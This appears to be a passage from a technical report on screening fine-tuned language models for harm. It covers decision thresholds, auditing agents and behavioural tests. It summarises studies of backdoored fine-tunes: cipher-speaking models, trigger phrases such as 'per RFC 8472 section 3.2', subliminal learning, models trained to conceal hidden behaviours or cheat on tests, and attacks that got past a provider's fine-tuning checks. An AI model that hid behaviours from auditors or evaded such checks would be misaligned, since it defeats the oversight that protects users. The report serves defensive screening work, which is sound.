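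Expected reach can matter more than the risk score when deciding which models to check first. Suppose one fine-tune has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and will get 50,000 downloads, while another has a 2% chance and will get 20. The expected number of harmful downloads is 50 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the first should be checked first if the possible harms are equally severe. An adapter that targets one particular child is an exception.

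Reach is hard to predict at upload, when every model has zero downloads. A hub could estimate it from the popularity of the uploader and the base model, but individual users rank fourth among Hugging Face's sources of new trending models, so an upload from someone unknown can become popular. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of reach because automated systems inflate them, especially for small models.

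A hub could instead update its priorities as downloads come in, for example by testing every fine-tune that passes 1,000 downloads, whatever its score. This would limit the damage from a popular harmful model. But because interest peaks early, many people may have downloaded the model before the test finishes.

Withdrawing a missed model is mainly an option for providers, and it limits the damage only if someone discovers the problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that CivitAI relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful models. If a missed model would do steady harm for six weeks, but a provider finds and withdraws it after one, it does about a sixth of the harm.

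### The cost-based rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle that a decision-maker should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a fine-tune is harmful. C_false is the extra cost of acting on a harmless fine-tune rather than leaving it alone, and C_miss is the extra cost of leaving a harmful one alone rather than acting on it.

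If the screener acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the action is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_false. If the screener does nothing, the expected cost is pC_miss. Acting is better when

(1 − p)C_false < pC_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The screener usually has a risk score rather than a probability. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the score, meaning how many times as common that score is among harmful fine-tunes as among benign ones. The odds that the fine-tune is harmful are L × π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. The rule above requires these odds to exceed C_false/C_miss, so the screener should act when

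L > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π)/π

In the running example, (1 − π)/π is 499. Suppose a miss costs $50,000, a further test costs $20 and wrongly blocking a harmless fine-tune costs $2,000. All three figures are invented.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability of harm is above | Act if the likelihood ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further test | $20 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 | 0.2 |
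| Block | $2,000 | 3.8%, or 1 in 26 | 20 |

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. His example is a widely used loan dataset whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A screener could make a similar mistake by counting the $20 test cost only for benign fine-tunes, when testing harmful ones also costs $20. Correcting this would lower C_miss only from $50,000 to $49,980 here, but the error could be large for an expensive test.

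The rule also needs a reasonable estimate of prevalence. Ling and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the prior probability of the rare class has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false alarm. If only 1 in 10,000 fine-tunes were harmful, the likelihood ratio needed for a $20 test would rise from 0.2 to 4, and the ratio needed for a block would rise from 20 to 400. The probabilities in the table wouldn't change, but fewer fine-tunes would reach them.

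A classifier's output needs the same correction. Suppose a screener trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign fine-tunes, and the classifier gives a new model a score of 0.7. Even if 0.7 is an accurate probability for that training mix, Elkan's formula for a change in base rate lowers it to about 0.5% at the running example's prevalence, which justifies a test but not a block. On this classifier's scale, the threshold would be 0.17 for the test and 0.95 for the block.

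Many classifiers rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. Ling and Sheng describe a method that needs only a good ranking. It tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The labelled examples must include harmful ones.

### Two actions, two thresholds

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent had a recall of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate and 60.1% at 5%. The table applies those rates to the running example and splits the fine-tunes into three bands by score. It assumes for now that the $20 test makes no mistakes.

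| Score band | Harmful | Benign | Likelihood ratio | Harm avoided by acting on the whole band | Cost of testing the band | Cost of wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of benign fine-tunes | 11.2 | 100 | 56 | $562,000 | $2,200 | $200,000 |
| Next 4% | 0.8 | 399 | 1.0 | $39,000 | $8,000 | $798,000 |
| Remaining 95% | 8.0 | 9,481 | 0.42 | $399,000 | $190,000 | $19 million |

With these costs, testing is worthwhile in every band, but blocking is worthwhile only in the top one. The screener should test all 10,000 fine-tunes unless the score can pick out a group in which harm is less than a fifth as likely as average. Testing and blocking need separate thresholds on the same risk score, because a single threshold low enough for testing would block thousands of harmless models, while one high enough for blocking would leave nearly nine of the 20 harmful models untested.

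Thresholds can also differ between fine-tunes, as they do between payments in Elkan's credit card example. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $10 payment only if the chance is above 40%.

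Missing a harmful fine-tune does more harm if its expected audience is large, as with the $1,000 payment, and less if the provider would catch and withdraw it within a week, as in the $10 case. If quick withdrawal cuts the harm from a miss to a sixth, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a test rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and the ratio needed to justify a block rises from 20 to 120.

### When the further test makes mistakes

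A real test will sometimes pass a harmful fine-tuned model or flag a harmless one. Doctors face the same problem when they choose between sending a patient home, running a test and starting treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a solution by Pauker and Kassirer, which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The test is useful only between them, because below the lower one even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it.

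For a screener, the three choices are to release the fine-tune, test it or block it immediately. Let the test have a recall of r, a false positive rate of f and a cost of t. If the screener blocks whatever fails the test, then testing is better than releasing when

odds of harm > (t + f × C_block) / (r × C_miss − t)

and blocking immediately is better than testing when

odds of harm > ((1 − f) × C_block − t) / ((1 − r) × C_miss + t)

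where C_block is the cost of a wrongful block. Suppose the $20 test catches 80% of harmful fine-tunes and wrongly fails 5% of benign ones:

| | Perfect test | 80% recall, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Test if the probability of harm is above | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| Same threshold as a likelihood ratio | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Block without testing if the probability is above | 99% | 16% |
| Same threshold as a likelihood ratio | 49,400 | 94 |

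The lower threshold rises more than sevenfold, mainly because of wrongful blocks. Each benign fine-tune sent to the test now costs $120 on average, made up of $20 for the test and $100 for the 5% chance of a $2,000 wrongful block. Testing all 10,000 models is no longer worthwhile, and only the top one of the three score bands above still justifies a test. At 80% recall, testing every model would be worthwhile again only if the test's false positive rate were below about 3%.

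The upper threshold falls because a clean result is less reassuring. A fine-tune with a 16% chance of being harmful still has a nearly 4% chance after passing the test, which is about where blocking becomes worthwhile. Fine-tunes in the top score band have, on average, about a 10% chance of being harmful, so most of them should probably be tested before anyone blocks them.

These thresholds are correct only if r and f hold for the fine-tunes that reach the test. If the score and the test tend to miss the same harmful models, the test will add less than the formula implies.

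### What Youden's index assumes

Some researchers pick the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate, a difference called Youden's index, to avoid deciding how bad a missed model is compared with a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use this rule as a fallback. The rule still implicitly weights the two errors against each other, and that weighting depends on the prevalence of harmful models.

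Lowering the threshold improves the index as long as recall rises by more than the false positive rate. In the running example, one percentage point of recall is 0.2 harmful fine-tunes, and one percentage point of the false positive rate is 99.8 benign ones. The index gives these equal weight, so maximizing it can add up to 499 false alarms for each extra harmful fine-tune caught. If a miss costs $50,000, this weighting implies that a false alarm costs about $100, which is too high for the $20 test and far too low for the $2,000 block.

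The index can score two operating points almost equally even when one produces far more false alarms. Egler and colleagues' agent scores 55.2 points at a false positive rate of 1% and 55.1 at 5%. At 5%, it raises 399 more false alarms than at 1% and catches, on average, less than one more harmful fine-tune.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that Youden's J always weights a miss (1 − π)/π times as heavily as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. The two errors count equally only if half of all cases are positive, although Youden's original article described the index as treating them as equally undesirable. Using the index for lung cancer in both men and women implies that a missed case matters less in a man because the disease is more common in men. Smits finds it hard to imagine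 an oncologist holding that view.

Smits allows that the index can suit screening for a rare disease when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. It might similarly suit a first screen for fine-tunes if the next check costs about $100. For other costs, *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a weighted version. In this report's terms, it amounts to maximising R − wF, where w = (C_false/C_miss) × (1 − π)/π. This w equals the likelihood-ratio threshold above.

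### If nobody can put a price on a miss

One objection is that any dollar figure for a miss is made up. No accounting method can put a price on the abuse of a child, and a backdoor might do nothing for years and then cause a disaster. Elkan's rule does not require money, because misses and false alarms can be weighed in any common unit and only the ratio of their weights affects the decision. But the screener still has to compare very different things, such as a customer's lost week and a victim's suffering.

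Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed harmful model is than a false alarm, even if nobody states the ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This implies a threshold of 10% and means that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A policy team could similarly state how many harmless fine-tunes it would be willing to test, or to block, to stop one harmful one.

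The thresholds people say they would use may differ from calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis was around 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be partly because doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In one study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

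A screener may feel the same about blocking 25 harmless models to stop one harmful one, which the 3.8% threshold allows at the margin. If it blocks only when harm is more likely than not, it treats a wrongful block as being as bad as a miss. It should then either raise its $2,000 estimate or explain why the two errors deserve equal weight.

Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options over a range of reasonable thresholds, and this often makes an exact ratio unnecessary. For the agent of Egler and colleagues, the best of the known operating points depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth:

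| False alarms that one miss is worth | Best false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0% |
| 10 to 512 | 1% |
| 512 to about 1,190 | 5% |
| Over about 1,190 | 100%, meaning act on everything |

Someone who considers a missed model as bad as 50 false alarms would choose the same operating point as someone who considers it as bad as 400. The boundaries of the range over which each operating point is best are rough because the benign sample was so small. These ranges would be narrower for a detector with more operating points.

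The screener should fix the range of thresholds before seeing the results, because a wide range can hide a choice just as a single threshold can. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but decides in advance to interpret only those from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as much as about 19 unnecessary escalations at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 at 30%.

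For the worst harms, a screener could set a minimum recall instead. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) ranks patients' conditions by severity, caps the chance of putting a patient in too mild a category, and then reduces the remaining errors. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a paper on software for the method, explains that the user also sets the acceptable risk that the true error rate exceeds the cap. A model hub could rank child abuse imagery as most severe, followed by backdoors and then removed refusals. Labelling an abuse-imagery adapter as merely "uncensored" would then count as a serious error, even though the screen had flagged it.

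Proving a minimum recall requires enough harmful test examples. Suriyakumar and colleagues report perfect recall on 18 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters and 74 FLUX.1-dev adapters. At 95% confidence, the miss rate on similar adapters could still be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for FLUX.1-dev. Only the FLUX result could therefore support a promise of at least 95% recall, and only for adapters like those tested.

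Requiring a minimum recall can also cause a large number of false alarms when the detector is weak. To raise recall from 60.1% to 95%, Egler and colleagues' agent might have to flag about 8,800 of the 9,980 benign fine-tunes, assuming recall rises steadily beyond its last reported point. That could be acceptable if each alert leads to a $20 test, but no hub could block that many harmless models.

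## Testing the behaviour of flagged fine-tunes

A high risk score is evidence that a fine-tune's internals have changed in a suspicious way, but the model may still handle every request safely. Behavioural testing checks this by running the fine-tune on prompts and judging its answers. If the model explains how to build a bomb, a reviewer can see the harmful behaviour directly in the answer. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the tester may have asked the wrong questions or too few.

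### What providers already test

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tunes of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the fine-tune and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm. The customer can't deploy the model if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict.

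OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 safety categories, including illicit advice, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the fine-tune if too many answers in any category fail.

Neither company's documentation gives the thresholds, the number of test prompts or the error rates. An attacker can also evade any fixed test by training a model to misbehave only under conditions the test doesn't include. Egler and colleagues made eight such models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its defences. They picked attacks that would succeed, so the result doesn't show what share of attacks OpenAI stops.

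Scanning the training data didn't help much either. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the eight training sets. One set contained ten malicious examples among 990 ordinary ones, and the tool flagged some of the ordinary examples but none of the malicious ones.

Most of these models look fairly safe until the tester finds the right prompt. Egler and colleagues illustrate their tools with an example in which a model gives harmful answers to 4% of plain requests and 57% of requests that begin with a trigger phrase.

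### An agent that looks for the right question

Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent the training data, the base model and the fine-tune, and left it to work out how to make the fine-tune misbehave. It could use six tools:

- read individual training examples
- have a smaller model go through the whole training set in chunks and pick out suspicious examples
- send the same prompt to the base model and the fine-tune
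- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, called HEx-PHI
- run the same benchmark with the requests altered, for example by adding a trigger or putting them into a cipher
- write and run code

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, chose its own steps and then assigned a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserved 9 and 10 for severe and systematic safety failures.

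One of the eight attacks trains a model to hold harmful conversations in a letter-substitution cipher called Walnut53. A fixed benchmark in plain English would miss this behaviour. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent both the base model and the fine-tune an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tune replied in cipher with a set of instructions, which the agent decoded.

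A second attack uses a subtler code that hides a message in the last word of each line of a poem. Two others teach the model to stop refusing requests when it sees a particular system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). The rest are the set with ten hidden examples, a set of insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, the same code with a trigger, and a set of number sequences written by a misaligned model. The last is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

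Egler and colleagues trained the five benign models on two general instruction sets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), data on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for explicitly educational purposes. With each set of tools, they audited each of the 13 models 20 times, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

| Tools | Recall at F = 0% | Recall at F = 1% | Recall at F = 5% |
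|---|---|---|---|
| Query both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and query both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same two, plus the standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same two, plus summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| The same two, plus the tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
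| The same two, plus the tailored benchmark, summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

When the agent asked questions without seeing the training data, it achieved 1.4% recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is barely better than guessing. The training data give the agent something to test, such as an odd phrase that keeps appearing at the start of prompts.

More tools also raised the scores of some benign models, which is why the largest tool set does so badly at a false positive rate of zero. The agent's findings about these models were often correct. For example, the Kashmiri model did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. Training on Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals, and an agent with more tools is more likely to notice. However, the agent gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false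 medical information.

Some of these "false alarms" would therefore be correct under a policy that counts accidental damage as harmful. Others occur because a capable agent can use tailored prompts to get a harmful answer from a harmless model, so a harmful answer counts against a fine-tune only if the base model refuses the same prompt.

### How much the 1% figure is worth

The main result, 56.2% recall at a 1% false positive rate, uses a threshold of 9. At that threshold, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 benign ones. Avoiding that false positive requires a threshold of 10, which only ten harmful audits reached, so recall falls to 6.2%. If the benign audit had scored 8 instead of 9, Egler and colleagues could have reported 56.2% recall with no false positives.

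One false alarm in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the agent would raise about 465 false alarms if it audited all 10,000 fine-tunes in the running example, and its precision would be 2.4%.

But the 100 audits were not independent trials, because they covered only five models. Twenty audits of the Alpaca model give useful evidence about that model but almost none about a customer's poetry generator. For estimating the share of benign fine-tunes that the agent would flag most of the time, the sample size is five. The agent flagged none of the five that often, which puts the 95% upper bound on that share at 45%. The real share is surely far lower, but the experiment is too small to show how much lower. Egler and colleagues also chose some of the benign models because they were hard cases, so ordinary customers'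 models might cause fewer false alarms.

The 56.2% recall has a similar problem because it averages over eight attacks that the agent detected with very different success. Backdoored code got some of the highest scores, while subliminal learning was caught least often. A provider whose attackers favoured subliminal learning would see much lower recall.

Egler and colleagues had one agent read the reports of ten earlier audits of the same model, investigate further and give a final score. With only the training examples and model queries as tools, this raised recall from 5.6% to 49.4% at zero false positives, and from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

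A single audit with those two tools takes several minutes and costs about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. The ten-audit version must cost at least $10 per model. That comes to a little over $1,100 for the 111 alerts in the running example, but more than $100,000 for all 10,000 fine-tunes.

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so an agent built today would probably find more. But a stronger model is not always usable. Egler and colleagues didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards blocked work with ciphers and with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Attackers will also adapt, and could use added training examples to tell the auditor that the dataset is harmless, although the team's own attempts to distract the agent failed.

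### When there is no training data

A hub usually can't see the training data, so only the weakest rows of the table apply to it. Internal scores and readouts might compensate by suggesting what to ask the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much internal tools help an agent find a hidden behaviour without the training data.

Researchers trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and concealment method, 56 in total.

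Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw text completions, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
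| Many imagined user messages, prompted the same way | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words forced, prompted the same way | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools rely only on the model's outputs. They work because a second model writes a wide variety of inputs and the agent gets all the results at once. When the agent had to run the same techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

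Five internal tools, which read or altered the model's activations, raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were taught from documents and trained with the weaker concealment method. On models trained with the stronger method, the tools lowered its average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence without the agent benefiting from it. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made the agent do worse, because the models falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the agent wasted time on it. This would be especially troublesome in screening,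 since a benign fine-tune might confess too.

AuditBench can be used to rank tools, but its success rates can't go into the formulas for precision and alert volume. All 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour, so there were no benign models from which to measure a false positive rate. The agent also knew there was a behaviour to find, and it would make ten guesses even about a harmless model.

The internal tools in that comparison mostly examine the fine-tune by itself. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tried model diffs on the same 56 models. One method keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight change, which should keep the implanted behaviour and remove much of the rest. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models taught from documents but hardly better than the baseline on models taught from conversations, and a hub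 can't know which kind it has.

A hub should turn the diff into test prompts automatically. If a readout of the kind Petrowitsch and colleagues studied ranks "whale" first, a program should write 200 varied prompts about whales and pass the answers to the agent. Giving the agent only a list of words will probably work less well, because it might not ask about whales.

Narrow adapters are easier to test because they have right and wrong answers. Lelle backdoored adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The adapter labelled an attack as harmless when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before it. Lelle then put other phrases in front of known attacks and counted how often the label flipped. The tester didn't need the exact trigger, because a fully backdoored adapter's label also flipped 96% of the time with other RFC numbers. It flipped only 17%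 of the time with similar references to other standards.

Even when the test included no phrases close to the trigger, this method caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters with no false positives. Its thresholds also carried over to a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model, whereas Lelle's weight score did not. The calibration used 34 adapters, most of them backdoored. Even if all 34 had been clean, zero false positives would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 8%. When Lelle switched to a trigger made of common English words, one of the method's two statistics failed entirely.

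### How many answers to sample

Even with the right kind of prompt, a harmful behaviour may appear only occasionally. If it appears with probability p in each of N independent answers, the arithmetic is the same as for false alarms in a test of benign fine-tunes:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a 95% chance, the tester needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) answers, or about 3/p for small p.

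| The behaviour appears in | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Total for the 111 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 29 | about 3,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 330,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 3.3 million |

Even at the rate in the last row, a popular fine-tune that writes a million answers a month would produce about 100 harmful ones. A benchmark with 330 prompts would have only a 3% chance of showing even one.

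The formula assumes that p is the same for every answer, but behaviour usually depends on the prompt. Suppose a fine-tune always misbehaves on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A tester who tries ten different prompts 100 times each has about a 10% chance of finding the problem, while one who tries 1,000 different prompts once each will almost certainly find it. It is therefore usually better to try more prompts than to repeat the same ones. If a backdoor has no effect without its trigger, p is zero on ordinary prompts, and no number of answers to them will reveal it.

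Larger samples also produce more mistakes by the judge, which is normally another language model. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 false hits. A behaviour with p = 1/10,000 adds only about three real ones, so somebody has to read the flagged answers before drawing any conclusion.

### Making rare behaviour appear sooner

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a way to reduce the number of answers by exaggerating what fine-tuning changed. The method works on logits, the scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* replaces the fine-tune's logits with

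amplified logits = fine-tune's logits + α × (fine-tune's logits − base model's logits)

where α sets the strength. The tester draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is proportional to

P_fine-tune × (P_fine-tune / P_base)^α

A token that fine-tuning made more likely therefore becomes more likely still. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, the tenfold increase applies again, and the token's probability becomes about 9% after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. A harmful answer depends on many such tokens, so the effect on whole answers can be much larger.

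Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. One answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 when the effect of fine-tuning was amplified with α = 0.3. A tester would therefore need about 90 amplified answers, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones, to have the same chance of seeing a harmful answer. Each amplified answer requires running both the original and fine-tuned models, so the computation needed falls by a factor of about 170 rather than 330.

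The method also made a backdoored model reveal its secret phrase without the trigger in one answer out of 50, up from one in 5,000. This worked only because the backdoor was flawed and already leaked the phrase slightly. Amplification would fail if an attacker trained a model to give no hint of the phrase without its trigger.

Users will get the unamplified model, and amplification badly distorts how often a model misbehaves. In another experiment, Goodfire amplified a model that had completed only 5% of a training run, and it complied with a harmful request in 1 answer out of 25. Without amplification, the same model refused all 50,000 times, and even the fully trained model complied in only 1 answer out of 100. Amplification correctly showed where the training was heading but exaggerated the rate, so a provider that blocked fine-tunes based on amplified rates would block models for things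 they never do.

Choosing α is also hard for a screener with thousands of models. The value must be high enough to reveal the behaviour but low enough to keep the text coherent. The right choice depends on how much the logits differ, so Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in its three experiments. A fixed α would exaggerate the effects of a long training run more than those of a short one. Goodfire also gives no false positive rate for a range of benign fine-tunes, which matters because ordinary training often weakens refusals slightly, and amplification could turn that into open compliance.

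An amplified answer is best used as a lead for further testing. If the amplified model recommends buying a gun to settle a marital dispute, the tester can write many ordinary prompts about family conflicts and see how the unamplified fine-tune responds.

### Stopping a test early

Some fine-tunes behave so differently from their base models that a few dozen answers are enough to show the difference. However, checking the results of an ordinary statistical test after every batch and stopping as soon as they look significant raises the false positive rate, because each extra check is another chance for a result to look significant by luck.

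Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a test that a screener can check after every prompt. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the two models behave the same:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Give the next prompt to both models and score each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the scores b for the base model and b′ for the fine-tune.
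3. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where φ is a small neural network that has learned from the earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ, and ε is the amount of change the tester will tolerate.
4. If the stake reaches 1/α, stop and report a shift. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue.

Here α is the maximum false positive rate. If the behaviour has not shifted by more than ε, every bet is fair or worse, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the tester looks. φ must be trained only on earlier prompts, because otherwise the bettor would know the outcome before placing the bet.

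If each prompt multiplied the stake by 1.03, the stake would pass 20 after 102 prompts. Lowering the limit on the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the required stake to 1,000, which would take 234 prompts. A limit 50 times stricter therefore little more than doubles the length of the test, which is useful when harmful fine-tunes are rare.

Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three small language models, then tested ten versions of each for toxicity, with ε = 0 and α = 5%. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed only hundreds for versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model.

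Almost every fine-tune changes its base model's behaviour, which is what customers pay for, so with ε = 0 and enough prompts the test would correctly flag nearly all of them as different. A screener has to choose an ε that covers normal fine-tuning, which means measuring how much behaviour changes in a calibration set of benign fine-tunes. The error guarantee then covers fine-tunes whose behaviour changed by less than ε, which are not necessarily the harmless ones. The test also detects change in either direction, so it can flag a model that has become less toxic.

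Early stopping also yields limited savings, because the test stops early only when it detects a shift and cannot show that a model is unchanged. About 100 of the 111 alerts in the running example are benign, and testing most of the benign ones would use the screener's full budget.

### How much safety scores vary

Even a perfectly run test can give different results for models that ought to be the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. Some further runs brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share each model fulfilled.

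In the most extreme case, a Llama model had fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly, depending only on the seed. The gap is about 40 requests. A pass threshold between those two figures would block one customer and accept another who had submitted the same data with the same settings. (Seeds can't explain the failure in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, because that developer had kept the seed the same.)

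Part of the variation comes from the test itself, since a model that picks its words partly at random gives different answers each time. Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on single models and found that the scores varied, generally more for fine-tunes than for base models. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces this variation. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero also reduces it, but users will normally run the model at a higher temperature, where the Llama models were more harmful on average.

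The rest is a real difference between models. When two seeds give different scores at a temperature of zero, one model is less safe on those prompts, and averaging the scores would hide the difference. A screener should therefore judge the exact model that people will use and not carry over a pass from an earlier training run. OpenAI lets customers use checkpoints from the last three passes through the data as well as the final model. Its guide describes a safety check on the resulting model but mentions no separate check for the earlier checkpoints, each of which could behave differently.

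In every combination Fraser and colleagues tried, training on the original harmless data substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. The increase was far smaller when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. If a policy counted every such loss of refusals as harmful, harmful fine-tunes of small models would be common, not 20 in 10,000. The benchmark may overstate the danger, since it counts any answer that fulfils a request, including a mild answer to a request for hate speech. But a provider that sets its pass threshold at the base model's score should expect to block many honest customers.

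## Ordering the checks, from automatic score to human review

Scoring a fine-tune's adapter weights takes a little matrix arithmetic, an agent's audit takes several minutes and a dollar or more, and a human review can take hours. A screener can use all three by arranging them as tiers in a sequence, often called a cascade, where each tier after the first runs only on the fine-tunes that the previous one flagged.

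### Error rates and cost of a sequence

Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the first tier. Let R₂ be the share of harmful fine-tunes flagged by the second tier among those that the first tier flagged, and let F₂ be the same share for benign ones. A fine-tune reaches the end only if every tier flags it, so the rates multiply:

recall of the sequence = R₁ × R₂ × …

false positive rate of the sequence = F₁ × F₂ × …

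These formulas are exact, but R₂ and F₂ are hard to find in published work. Researchers usually test a check on its own, and its error rates may differ on fine-tunes that another check has already flagged. Using the published rates means assuming that the two checks make their errors independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weight score has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, with 56.2% recall and a 1% false positive rate, then audits whatever the score flags. If the errors are independent, the running example works out as follows:

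| | Harmful | Benign | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fine-tunes | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the score | 18 | 499 | 517 | 3.5% |
| Flagged by the score and the audit | 10 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
| Flagged by the audit alone, run on everything | 11 | 100 | 111 | 10% |

Auditing all 10,000 fine-tunes takes 19 times as many audits as running the checks in sequence. It finds about one more harmful model and raises 95 more false alarms.

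To get the expected cost per fine-tune, let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of the score, the audit and the human review. Let q₁ be the share of fine-tunes that the score flags and q₂ the share that both the score and the audit flag:

expected cost = c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₂c₃

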